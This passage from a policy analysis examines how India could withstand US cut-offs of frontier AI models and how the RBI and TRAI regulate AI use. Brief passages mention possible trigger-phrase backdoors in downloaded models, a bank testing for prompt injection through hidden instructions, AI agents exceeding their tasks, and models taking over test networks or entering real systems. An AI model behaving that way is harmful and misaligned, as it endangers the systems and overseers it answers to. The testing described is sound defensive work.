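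But BIS can change its rules quickly. Its November rule took effect on the day it was published, with public comments to follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule added licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. India was not on the list, but it could be added unexpectedly, as Singapore and Brazil may have been.

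The same rule gives data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. India could reasonably cite this as a precedent and ask that its government agencies get at least 90 days to stop using an American model.

The US government would insist on an exception for emergencies and would probably have used it in June, because officials believed the safeguards had failed. An agreement could still include some modest terms that India lacked in June. It could require US officials to tell India the reason for a cut-off within a day or two and to review the cut-off after a fixed period. It could also let CERT-In keep working on flaws it had already found.

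### Contracts with developers

A contract can make an interruption less damaging, although it cannot oblige Anthropic to break American law and most contracts would excuse the company for obeying a government order. An Indian agency could require Anthropic to give immediate notice, refund prepaid fees, return stored data in a usable format and help the agency move to another model. It could also ask Anthropic to keep an older model available, since the June directive did not affect the company's other models.

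The agency also has to know which tools it would lose if access were cut off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every tool that calls a restricted model, including those that reach it through another supplier or under a different model name. Many Indian departments buy software from contractors and may not know which model it uses, so they should ask bidders for this information in tenders.

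The agency should test its important tasks on the backup model in advance, because the same prompt can produce different results on another model. It should also run on the backup for a day every few months, so that it finds faults before an emergency.

Indian technology companies face an additional problem because the directive also applied to foreigners working in the United States. Tata Consultancy Services plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees across 56 countries, according to Anthropic's partnership announcement. If the June directive were repeated, an Indian engineer in New Jersey could lose access to the model while an American colleague kept it. Clients might then prefer teams made up of Americans, and a contract with Anthropic would not protect the company from that.

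### Hosting models in India

In August Anthropic said Indian customers would soon be able to use Claude running on servers in India, through Amazon's Bedrock service. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay in the country. The service is aimed at organisations that need local processing, such as banks, insurers and public agencies. Axis Bank and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, were already using Claude.

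This solves a problem for companies that must keep data in India. The RBI, for example, requires companies to store payment data only in India (Lakshmi T, 2026, *Explained*). But Anthropic rents the capacity from Amazon, so American companies control both the model and the machines it runs on.

The June letter even covered this arrangement. It required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, according to Mayer Brown. Commerce also treated access to a model as a form of transfer. On that reading, Amazon would have needed a licence to let an Indian bank use a copy of Fable 5 already stored in an Indian data centre.

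India would be better protected if its own staff ran the model on government machines, because nobody abroad could switch it off remotely. But even if Anthropic agreed, the US Commerce Department would probably have to approve the export, and American law would still apply to the copy. If the US withdrew the licence, India would have to give up the model or openly defy the US government, and it would get no further updates either way. Local hosting is worth having for privacy, but officials should not count on it as a backup.

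### More than one supplier

A second supplier would have helped in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, as did Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. But the leading developers are all American, so one broad US order could cut off access to all their models.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 4% chance that Washington restricts any one company's models and a separate 2% chance that it restricts every American frontier model for India. An agency with one American supplier then has about a 6% chance of losing its model in a given year. The chance of losing access to all its suppliers' models is about 2.2% with two American suppliers and about 2% with three. Adding a second American supplier therefore removes most of the risk that more American suppliers could remove. To reduce the remaining risk, the agency needs a non-American model or one that it already holds.

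During the shutdown, the AI startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, according to Lakshmi T. Price was also a reason, because the Chinese models cost much less. Startups can switch this quickly partly because they have few rules to satisfy. A government department would have to check security and accuracy first, so it should complete those checks before it needs to switch.

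### Open-weight models

An open-weight model gives the strongest protection against a cut-off, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. India could keep tested copies of several good models on government machines and replace them as better ones appear.

Keeping one copy of a large model running would cost little, about ₹91 lakh (₹9.1 million, or roughly US$100,000) a year. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it with some room to spare. The estimate assumes the chips run all year at the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised price of ₹65 an hour each. One copy would serve only a few important offices, but departments could add more copies during an emergency if the Mission had set aside the chips.

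The main weakness of these models is that they trail the best closed ones. The gap matters most in cyber defence and less in routine work. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the flaw demonstration that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, so India could have used Kimi to continue at least that kind of security work.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and India has treated Chinese technology as a security risk since a deadly border clash in 2020. Some concerns apply only to Chinese chatbots and apps, which send users' data to the developer. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers because of the risk to confidential documents. At about the same time, Vaishnaw said India could deal with the privacy problem by hosting DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers. He was right about privacy, since a model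 on a disconnected machine cannot send anything to China.

A Chinese model can still pose risks after it is downloaded. Its developer could have trained it to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which testers might never try. The model may also give Beijing's version of the border dispute or avoid the subject. Testing can reduce these risks but can't rule out hidden behaviour. Indian agencies could use Chinese models for translation or for searching public documents, and have a second model and a human check any code before it goes into a government system.

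China could also restrict supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for future releases. The controls would therefore not affect copies India already has, but new models could arrive late or not at all. They also would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces, which Washington restricted in June. Indian users could keep using a Chinese chatbot, though that is the less secure option for government work.

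*Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes that the United States and India create a "corridor" for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Indian developers could then distill American models with permission, as an alternative to relying on Chinese models. If India held the resulting models itself, they would keep working after a cut-off.

India would have to persuade American companies to let it train its own models on their models' answers, a method called distillation, because their terms forbid customers to use those answers to build competitors. The companies might agree if the alternative was losing the Indian market to free Chinese models. But a distilled model is usually weaker than the one it learned from, and the US government might want to control distillation as well. India should settle in advance whether it may keep using models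 it has already trained if its access to the American ones is cut off.

### Indian models

The IndiaAI Mission received 506 proposals for Indian models by April 2025. It has since approved 20 models from 12 start-ups, according to Business Standard, although one of the 12 is Tech Mahindra, a large IT company. The government provides much of the computing. Jain and Thakur report, in a white paper published by the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, that about ₹4,563 crore of the Mission's ₹10,372 crore is for computing capacity and that the users included 58 government bodies by January 2026.

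The best-known result is Sarvam-105B, a 105-billion-parameter model that the company Sarvam launched at the February summit. Sarvam optimised it for Indian languages and trained it from scratch, so it doesn't depend on a foreign model. Soket is working on a model of about 120 billion parameters. Many of the others, such as BharatGen's 2.9-billion-parameter Param-1, are far smaller and better suited to a single job like answering farmers' questions. Several of the selected companies expect to release models over the next year or so.

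An official told Business Standard in November 2026 that the government's reported push for Indian models in critical sectors could extend to departments in the states as well as in Delhi, and could rule out foreign frontier models completely. An official also said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but the officials didn't say which models or tests they meant.

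A single percentage is a poor measure of how a weaker model compares with a stronger one, because the result varies widely across published tests. On Irregular's hard challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol's score was about 44% of the later GPT-6 Astra's. On the British institute's Zero Energy network, the figure was zero, because Astra took over the network and Sol did not. On the flaw demonstration behind the June directive, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 matched the much stronger Fable 5, so the figure was 100%.

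To reach 80% of Astra's score on the first two tests, an Indian model would have to be much better at cyberattacks than Sol. That is very hard to believe, because one of the world's best-funded developers built Sol and no Indian official has pointed to a comparable result. The claim is plausible for easier work such as summarising documents, and 80% may be too low for work in some Indian languages. The government could settle the question by running Indian and foreign models on the same unpublished tasks, with the same tools and spending limits, and releasing the scores for each kind of work.

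A department that uses only Indian models would not need to worry about another June letter. It would probably lose little in translation and office correspondence, but it could lose a great deal in finding software flaws. A strict Indian-only policy would also take Mythos away from CERT-In within weeks of the agency getting access. The government should therefore exempt security work on isolated copies of systems.

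Indian models also run on imported chips. The 38,000 already in the country would keep working if the United States stopped selling new ones, but Indian developers would fall further behind with each new generation of chips. Indian models can handle the government's ordinary work during a cut-off, but they cannot yet replace the few frontier models that India most wants for defence.

### Hearing about cryptographic weaknesses in time

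A government can also fall behind by not knowing what the models have found. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, digital signatures and private messages. The companies are keeping these weaknesses confidential. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but in early December US officials urged organisations to move to newer cryptography faster, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

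Keeping the details secret is sensible, since a published attack could harm everyone who hasn't yet replaced the weak method. But secrecy also gives a lasting advantage to the governments that know. American officials can fix their own systems first, and their intelligence agencies could in principle use the weakness against countries that don't know about it. India can't assume the US government will always want to warn it quickly.

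American officials get this information early partly because Anthropic has promised it to them. In June the company said it would quickly notify the government of serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and join a US clearinghouse for software flaws (Anthropic). India has no known equivalent. It could ask each developer that wants government business for a similar promise, but a developer may be unable to keep it if US officials object to sharing a particular finding.

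India needs to know only which method to replace, which products use it and how soon the replacement has to be finished. Developers and the US government should be more willing to share this than details of how the attack works. Naming the method would still help attackers, who could use a powerful model to search it for the same weakness. The warning would therefore have to go first to a few people at CERT-In and NCIIPC, and then to the banks and agencies that have to act.

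The best channel is probably a clause in a US–India agreement that gives CERT-In a confidential warning at the same time as other close partners receive one. India could seek the same arrangement with Britain, whose cyber agency has publicly discussed the new findings. Indian cryptographers should also test widely used methods themselves with the strongest models they can get. They are unlikely to find everything the American companies find, but the testing would help them judge a vague warning.

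The value of an early warning depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose the US government learns of a weakness 60 days before India does. If a software update can fix it overnight, those 60 days are nearly all of the time India is exposed. If Indian agencies need a year to find and replace the weak method in thousands of systems, learning of it when the US does would let them finish only 60 days sooner, which is about a sixth of the repair time. A complete list of where each method is used might save much more time.

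Officials could start on that list now, without waiting for the US government or American AI companies. Each agency would record which cryptographic methods its systems use, who supplies them and whether it can change them without rebuilding the system. New contracts could require suppliers to make the methods replaceable. The most urgent systems are those holding information that must stay secret for decades, because a foreign agency may already be storing encrypted Indian messages in the hope of reading them later. Replacing the encryption method afterwards would not protect those copies.

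## Tighter rules for banks, telecoms and other critical sectors

India could regulate the organisations that use AI models instead of reviewing the models before release. A bank, for example, would have to test a model before using it for loan decisions, but the developer could still sell the same model to anyone else. The bank operates in India and must obey its regulator, so this approach avoids much of the difficulty of enforcing Indian rules abroad. India's central bank, the RBI, has taken this approach furthest, and the telecom regulator, TRAI, has drafted similar rules.

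### The RBI's June deadline

The RBI first addressed the AI that attackers might use. In early June 2026 it told banks and the other firms it regulates to complete a board-approved assessment of the gaps in their defences against frontier models such as Mythos by 30 June. They also had to set up a structured cybersecurity framework, test their defences with AI, identify existing weaknesses and draw up an action plan with deadlines, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Kawale and Panda (2026) for *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*. The Hindi-language *RBI AI cybersecurity guidelines* (Anshu, 2026) reported much the same tasks on 9 June.

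Three weeks is enough to scan a bank's websites and list the problems, but not to replace an old payments system. Kartik Shinde, a cybersecurity partner at the consultancy EY India, suggested starting with internet-facing systems and using any capable frontier model.

Few firms could have used Mythos itself. A fintech executive told Kawale and Panda that companies in the sector had asked for controlled access and were still waiting for Anthropic's approval. Firms were also considering whether using a foreign model might break data-localisation rules or expose how their systems were built. Because most banks were estimating the threat from a model they could not try, a clean result would have been weak evidence that they could withstand it.

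The RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said in June that the central bank was "fully prepared" for threats of this kind. By 30 October it was warning banks about rising cyberattacks and asking them to prove they complied with existing rules, according to VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026). The request for proof suggests the RBI no longer wanted to rely on banks' own assurances.

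### The RBI's guidance on the models banks use

On 3 December the RBI issued final guidance on the models that financial firms use themselves. It applies to nearly every kind of lender, from foreign banks to rural co-operatives, and to the companies that keep credit records, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). A firm remains accountable for the results of a model it buys and should have the model independently validated even if the seller has certified it. A board committee should approve any high-risk model, and staff must be able to override an AI system or switch it off. The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, had told bankers in August that final accountability lies with the bank, not the algorithm, as Raj (2026) reported in the Hindi-language *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*.

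The June draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), defines a model so broadly that a spreadsheet counts if a bank uses it to set lending rates. Under the draft, a bank should not use any model missing from its inventory. It should assign each model to a risk tier based on how much the business depends on it, how hard it is to understand and, for AI, how much autonomy it has. People who did not develop the model and do not own or use it should then validate it before and after it goes live.

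Several parts of the draft deal with problems that foreign AI models create:

- Contracts should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model, and give both the bank and its supervisor a right to audit.
- If a provider discloses too little about an AI model, the bank should identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting how it uses the model.
- The bank should decide in advance which changes are material, and validate and approve the model again after any such change.
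- It should plan for the model becoming unavailable, as happened in the June cut-off.

Customers should also know when they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a human. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, wrote in its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) that this turns what many firms treat as internal governance into an obligation to consumers.

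The draft has no penalty clause, and most of its provisions use "should". But the RBI supervises these firms closely and can punish poor controls under its general powers. In April 2024 it barred Kotak Mahindra Bank from taking on new customers online and issuing new credit cards because of weaknesses in the bank's IT systems, and it lifted the restrictions in February 2025. Banks that saw this happen to a competitor will probably treat the draft's recommendations as requirements.

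Timing may be a bigger problem. The draft gives a bank up to three months after finishing a validation to submit the report to the board's committee. Developers sometimes release a successor sooner than that, so a slow bank could approve a model that is already out of date.

### TRAI's draft for telecom companies

TRAI published its draft on 30 October 2026 and took comments until 27 November. It has set no date for a final decision. The draft covers licensed telecom operators, and companies authorised to build or run networks, if they use AI or plan to. Each would need a board-approved AI policy that sorts its systems into high, medium and low risk. According to *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026), an AI system that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area, while a chatbot for routine customer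 questions might rank lower.

EconoTimes reported that a designated officer would have to approve every AI system before the company used it. The company would first have to check whether the system works and meets requirements, and assess how it might affect people. It would have to repeat these checks before modifying the system. A safety committee under a senior executive would review the company's AI systems at least once a year. Requiring individual approval even for low-risk systems is stricter than the RBI's approach, which lets a bank delegate approval of everything below the high-risk tier. However, the approval may be a weaker safeguard in practice if the officer works for the company and is under pressure to launch.

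Operators would record and investigate all AI incidents and report the critical and high-severity ones to TRAI. The draft does not yet set a deadline for these reports, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. CERT-In's rules already require companies to report some attacks on AI systems within six hours, so a vague second deadline could cause confusion. If operators also grade the severity of their own incidents, they will have a reason to rate serious failures as moderate to avoid reporting them.

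TRAI's proposal would make telecom operators answerable for AI they buy from vendors as well as AI they build, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). TRAI also proposes a central database of AI incidents and a separate one for harm to telecom users. The incident database could be especially useful if it names the underlying model, because TRAI could then notice when the same model has failed at two companies.

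The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reported that TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said in September that operators should know whether they can quickly override a wrong decision and whether services would continue if an AI system became unavailable. An operator could test both in an afternoon drill, without any information from the developer.

| Measure | Who must act | Before an AI system goes live | Who checks | Penalty |
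|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBI instruction, June 2026 | Banks and other firms the RBI regulates | Nothing, because it deals with attackers' AI | The firm's board, then the RBI | None reported |
| RBI guidance, December 2026 | Lenders and credit-record companies | Independent validation, and approval by a board committee if high-risk | The firm's validators and auditors, with the RBI as supervisor | None in the June draft, but the RBI has general powers |
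| TRAI draft, October 2026 | Telecom operators and network companies that use AI | Assessments and a designated officer's approval | The company's committee, with TRAI receiving serious incident reports | None reported |

### The securities market and the power sector

Stockbrokers and other firms regulated by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) face demands like those on banks. Shinde told Kawale and Panda that these firms also had to assess their gaps against advisories about Mythos, which included adversarial testing with AI and AI-led scans for existing flaws. In February 2025, SEBI changed its regulations to make firms responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them. This gives brokers a strong reason to test a model but doesn't prescribe a particular procedure.

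Under the Central Electricity Authority's 2021 cybersecurity guidelines, electricity utilities must buy equipment from trusted sources or have it tested for malware before connecting it to the power system. A malware test would reveal very little about a language model, which could contain no malicious code and still give a grid operator a dangerous instruction. A frontier model connected to grid controls would need tests of its behaviour, ideally on a simulated network.

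### The case for leaving AI to each sector

IT ministry sources have argued that sectors differ in risk and that a strict general rule "affects everyone". This argument has considerable merit. A wrong answer from a system that routes phone calls can cut off a city, which justifies rules that a system for suggesting ringtones doesn't need. The RBI already knows how banks lend and has inspectors who visit them. A new AI regulator would take years to learn as much about every industry.

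Sector regulators can also move faster. The RBI finalised its guidance a little over five months after its June draft, and its instruction on Mythos gave firms less than a month. The government had not published its consultation paper on a general AI law when the RBI finished. The comparison is not entirely fair because a law needs Parliament's approval, but the RBI's guidance protects bank customers sooner.

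Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, similarly told TRAI that regulators should handle AI in their own fields, with an advisory body to help them apply common principles (RJIL, 2022). Jio had an obvious interest in dealing with a regulator it already knew, but the advisory body is still a sensible idea.

TRAI disagreed at the time. Its July 2023 recommendations on AI in telecoms (TRAI, 2023) called for a framework covering all sectors, with legally binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people, according to Legal 500. TRAI also wanted the government to set up an independent statutory authority immediately, Telangana Today's *TRAI moots setting up of statutory authority* reported. Lahoti later said the recommendations were with the government, according to Lokmat Times' *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*. TRAI's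 2026 draft is much narrower and applies the India AI Governance Guidelines to telecoms.

The ministry sources' objection is weaker against a review of only the few models that cross a capability threshold than against a rule that binds every user of AI. Under such a review, a small number of developers would do the paperwork. A shop using a chatbot to write advertisements would do none, though it might get the newest model late.

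### What sector rules miss

Sector rules leave a gap because general-purpose chatbots belong to no sector. When a bank's own assistant answers a customer's question about withdrawing a fixed deposit early, the RBI's guidance applies and the customer can ask for a human, but if the customer asks a chatbot instead, no banking regulator oversees its developer. Strict rules could widen this gap, because a bank might make its assistant so cautious that people prefer the chatbot.

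Sector rules also have no effect on an attacker's choice of model. The RBI can order banks to strengthen their defences, and its June instruction was a serious attempt to do so. But attackers can look for the weakest target, which may be a small co-operative bank or a supplier that no financial regulator supervises. A payments executive told Kawale and Panda that UPI's restricted membership helps limit its risks and that the industry's challenge is to install fixes fast enough. Faster fixes would help whichever model an attacker uses.

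Essential services depend on one another in ways that no single regulator fully sees. Indian banks send one-time passwords by text message, so an AI failure at a telecom company could stop customers from making payments even if every bank's systems worked. TRAI might see only a network fault, and the RBI only a payments problem. An interministerial group is preparing a cybersecurity strategy for finance with more than 50 recommendations, including common incident-reporting standards and clearer responsibilities for regulators, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*. Extending the reporting standards to telecoms and electricity would make them much more useful.

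Expertise is also scarce. Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reported in November that greater RBI scrutiny has led financial firms to hire security chiefs despite a shortage of skilled people. If the RBI, SEBI, TRAI and the power regulators each build an AI testing team, they will compete with those firms and with one another for staff. One central team that tests models for all of them would need fewer specialists and let the regulators concentrate on how their industries use the results.

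Even a bank with good staff cannot inspect the inside of a foreign developer's model. It can only test the model and ask the developer questions. A large bank may be able to negotiate for documents and audits, while a rural co-operative will probably have to accept the standard terms. The RBI's guidance helps both by giving every lender a reason to make the same demands. Developers may find it easier to write one good answer for the whole Indian market than to refuse hundreds of customers.

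Banks that test a model separately can also miss a problem that shared results would reveal. Suppose a model gives a seriously wrong answer about loan terms once in every 1,000 conversations, and 100 banks each test it on 500. About 61 banks will see no such error and may approve the model. Together, the 100 banks will see about 50 errors, easily enough for the RBI to notice the problem if somebody collects the results.

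### A bank adopts a new foreign model

Suppose a mid-sized Indian bank wants to use a new American model, hosted by its developer, to answer customer complaints and recommend decisions on small-business loans. The bank adds the model to its inventory and rates it high-risk because it would influence lending. It asks the developer for technical documents and audit rights. The developer sends its published safety report but will not describe the training data or allow an audit.

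Following the June draft, the bank limits the model's use. The model may summarise a loan application and draft a reply to a complaint, but an employee makes each decision. This removes a lot of the risk, although a busy employee may start to approve whatever the model suggests. The bank can check for that by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anyone objects.

The bank's validators then run old loan applications through the model twice, changing only the applicant's surname, to see whether caste or religion affects the answer. They also hide instructions in customers' letters, such as an order to reveal another person's balance, to see whether the model follows them. They practise working for a day without the model. The board's committee reads the results and approves the limited use.

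| Problem | Would the bank find it? | Could a national review help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats applicants differently by surname | Probably, with enough test cases | Only with the general tendency, because the bank's instructions and data also matter |
| It invents repayment terms in Tamil | Yes, if the bank tests in Tamil | Yes, by testing the language once for every user |
| A hidden instruction makes it leak customer data | Often, but new tricks will appear | Yes, by measuring how easily the model obeys such instructions |
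| The developer quietly changes the model | Perhaps, through monitoring | Yes, if developers must give notice of changes |
| The model can break into bank networks without help | Probably not, because safeguards hide the ability | Yes, with a version that has fewer safeguards |
| Criminals use it to write scams aimed at the bank's customers | No, because they use it elsewhere | In part, by requiring stronger safeguards before launch |

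The bank can judge better than a national reviewer how the model handles the bank's loans. But if the bank cancelled the purchase because it found the model too dangerous, the developer could still sell to every other customer in India, including criminals planning to steal from the bank. Only a national review could make the developer fix a dangerous fault before those customers got the model.

The RBI could connect the two kinds of test without waiting for a general law. Under its June draft, a provider's certificate does not replace the bank's own validation, but that rule concerns assurances from the provider. The RBI could still let banks rely on a government laboratory's report for the parts they cannot test, such as the model's cyber abilities, and focus their own testing on loans and customers.

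## The cost to innovation and the dispute over binding rules

A rule that binds AI developers is more contentious than one that binds banks, which were already used to taking orders from the RBI. Indian officials, companies and campaigners disagree about how much a rule for developers would slow the country's use of AI, and about whether to trust developers to test their own models.

### The case for not slowing down

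On 21 September 2026, after researchers at leading AI companies had publicly warned of catastrophic risks, IT ministry sources said India had no reason to slow its AI work. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports them as saying that India was "not at the frontier end" and had always meant to build applications and models that work for its people. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also considered wider adoption and managing its consequences a more immediate concern for India.

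This is a good argument against pausing Indian research. A company building a crop-advice app in Marathi adds nothing to the danger the researchers described. But the argument has little bearing on testing foreign models, because India could do that without pausing any work at home. Although the ministry refused to pause, the same sources said it was already tightening the rules on what companies must report after a cyber incident and how quickly. They counted AI agents that go beyond their assigned tasks as such incidents.

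Amal Mohanty, a lead author of the India AI Governance Guidelines, told DW that self-regulation gives developers more freedom to innovate than the EU's strict rules. Avirup Bose, a professor of competition law at Jindal Global University, worries about "regulatory clutter". A proposed digital competition law would already add restrictions, and Bose would rather have experts in each sector write its AI rules. Overlapping rules are a problem for a small firm that sells to both banks and hospitals. A central review of the underlying model could reduce the overlap if the sectoral regulators agreed to rely on the result.

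### Voluntary commitments suited to India

Nasscom, the main trade body for India's technology industry, welcomed the Guidelines. It said their statement that India needed no separate AI law at that stage matched its own position almost word for word, according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control*. ACT (2026), an app developers' trade body, made a similar case in a July letter about the work of the government's AI coordinating group. It asked officials to use light-touch measures aimed at identified harms and to build on existing law before creating new powers.

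The White House Accord of 29 September prompted some people in the industry to propose an Indian equivalent. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), a PTI report of 4 October, collected their views. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat wanted an industry commitment that AI works reliably across Indian languages and cultures and does not exploit people who know little about it. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research wanted a commitment to test systems before deployment, commission independent audits, report serious problems and name the people responsible for risks.

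Mandal's list is close to what a binding law might contain. A voluntary version could start sooner, and the signatories could revise it whenever the technology changed. But a company that found the tests inconvenient could skip them. India has already seen this weakness in the New Delhi commitments of February 2026, which did not oblige anyone to publish test results.

### Binding duties and independent testing

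In the PTI report, the strongest criticism of voluntary measures came from Nasscom's chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, who also heads the AI company Fractal. He called them "necessary but woefully insufficient" and wanted binding rules in areas including transparency. It is unclear whether he was speaking for Nasscom's members, so the trade body may not have changed its position since November 2025.

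Velamakanni argued that competent regulators in pharmaceuticals and aviation have improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation. The comparison supports giving a regulator expertise and real powers, but an AI review would need a much shorter timetable. The US drug regulator aims to decide on an ordinary new medicine in about ten months. That delay is tolerable because doctors may prescribe the medicine for decades, but a frontier model might have several successors within ten months.

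Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the AI testing specialist who wants a regulator able to delay unsafe releases, agreed that industry bodies can help set common benchmarks. But he told Business Standard in September that without legal authority, such a body works more as a "coordination forum". In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), Ajay Kumar proposed requirements that become stricter as a model's capabilities increase, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. He also wanted officials to have delegated authority to act when a new risk appears. Such authority would partly address the concern that a law would be out of date before Parliament could amend it.

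Others who want a law have different priorities. The lawyer Pavan Duggal called in May for a National AI Accountability Authority, according to NewKerala's *India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks* (2026). In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) wanted comprehensive legislation centred on protecting workers and on resilience to geopolitical shocks. Parliament could meet either demand without requiring anyone to test a frontier model before release.

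Chetan Mangalwedhe wants rules for models to stay voluntary for now, but he would make them binding where companies use AI in hiring, credit, insurance or public services. Like the RBI's guidance, this would protect a loan applicant but not limit how much a model could help an attacker. He and Padmanabhuni agree that India needs independent testing, so the government could build a testing team before it settles the dispute over binding rules.

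### Objections from civil society and the opposition

In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) argued that the Guidelines rely largely on industry self-regulation and avoid hard questions about accountability and liability. Sinha noted that the Guidelines attribute many problems to weak enforcement of existing laws but offer little to improve it. Law School Policy Review (2026) similarly argued that soft rules work only where companies tend to comply and officials can catch those that don't, and that India has struggled with both.

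Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* praised the Guidelines' emphasis on fairness and inclusion, but warned that putting innovation ahead of restraint could leave the safeguards with little effect. Critics quoted in DT Next's *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability* said citizens had no way to escalate a complaint. The Guidelines asked companies to set up grievance systems, but gave people no new right to appeal a company's answer.

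The government has written binding rules for deepfakes. Since February 2026, platforms have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Sinha had earlier observed that deepfakes were the only AI harm the government had chosen to regulate, and that it had avoided regulating facial recognition in public services.

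Such powers worry people who distrust the government more than they distrust AI companies. The opposition Indian National Congress said in *Modi govt's hypocrisy on AI* that the central government and states run by the ruling party had caused the deletion of nine of its AI-generated videos in six weeks. This is the party's own account, and it has an obvious interest in the dispute. But the complaint points to a real danger of a review law, which is that officials who can delay a model because it is "unsafe" may eventually decide that satire about ministers is unsafe.

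The best safeguard is to limit officials to testing for listed dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to bar them from considering a model's political answers. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, also wants any law to hold the state to the same standard as business. The courts seem unlikely to set such rules in Parliament's place. On 13 August the Supreme Court declined to issue guidelines on governments' own use of AI and told the central government to consider the petitioner's request (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*).

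Opposition politicians have said more about data than about testing. Before the February summit, Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house, warned of a US "chokehold" on India's data (Sharma, 2026, *Rahul Gandhi slams Government ahead of India AI Impact Summit 2026*). In April he questioned the government about its trade deal with the United States and said it was keeping India in the dark about how it would protect that data (ThePrint, 2026, *India kept in dark*). Keeping data in India would help with privacy, but officials would still not know what a foreign model can do.

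Some rights groups have been sceptical of warnings about catastrophe. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) described the catastrophic risks that dominated earlier AI summits as speculative. It appeared in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The description is now harder to defend for cyberattacks, because AI models have since taken over test networks without human help and entered real organisations' systems by accident. But the group's attention to surveillance and hate speech is still useful, because a frontier review would catch few of those harms.

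The two sides fear many of the same attacks. In Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), the experts' main concerns included large-scale cyberattacks, interference in elections and attacks on critical infrastructure. The two sides differ mostly over who should check the models and what should happen when a developer refuses.

### Documented launch delays

India has never run a full pre-deployment review, so there are no figures on how long one would delay products. The nearest evidence comes from AI products that launched late in other regulated markets.

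| Product and market | Length of delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unavailable for four weeks | An order from the data protection regulator |
| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | Nine weeks after India | The Irish data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot in China, 2023 | Over five months between the limited and public launches | New approval rules, and probably Baidu's own unfinished work |
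| Meta AI in the EU, 2024–25 | Nine months after India | A dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU, 2024–25 | Five months after the US | Apple cited EU competition law |
| GPT-5.6 worldwide, 2026 | 13 days between the preview and public launch | A request from the US government |

Regulation can delay AI products, sometimes by much longer than the 30 days that an Indian review might take. But only the Chinese and American cases involved anything like a review of a model before release. The others were disputes about personal data or competition. The longest delays came from open-ended disputes in which the company had to change its product or decide whether to launch it. The American review had a narrower purpose, and OpenAI's experts were available to answer questions.

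Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for delays that have other causes. Apple's case is unusually informative because the competition law applied to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs, in American English, months before they could use it on iPhones. So the law probably did affect Apple's decision to delay the iPhone release, although no regulator had ordered the company to wait.

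There is also evidence that legal duties need not delay a model's release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe on 7 August 2025, the same day as elsewhere and five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission could not yet enforce those duties, which weakens this evidence, but developers still had to prepare for them. The law did not require official approval before release.

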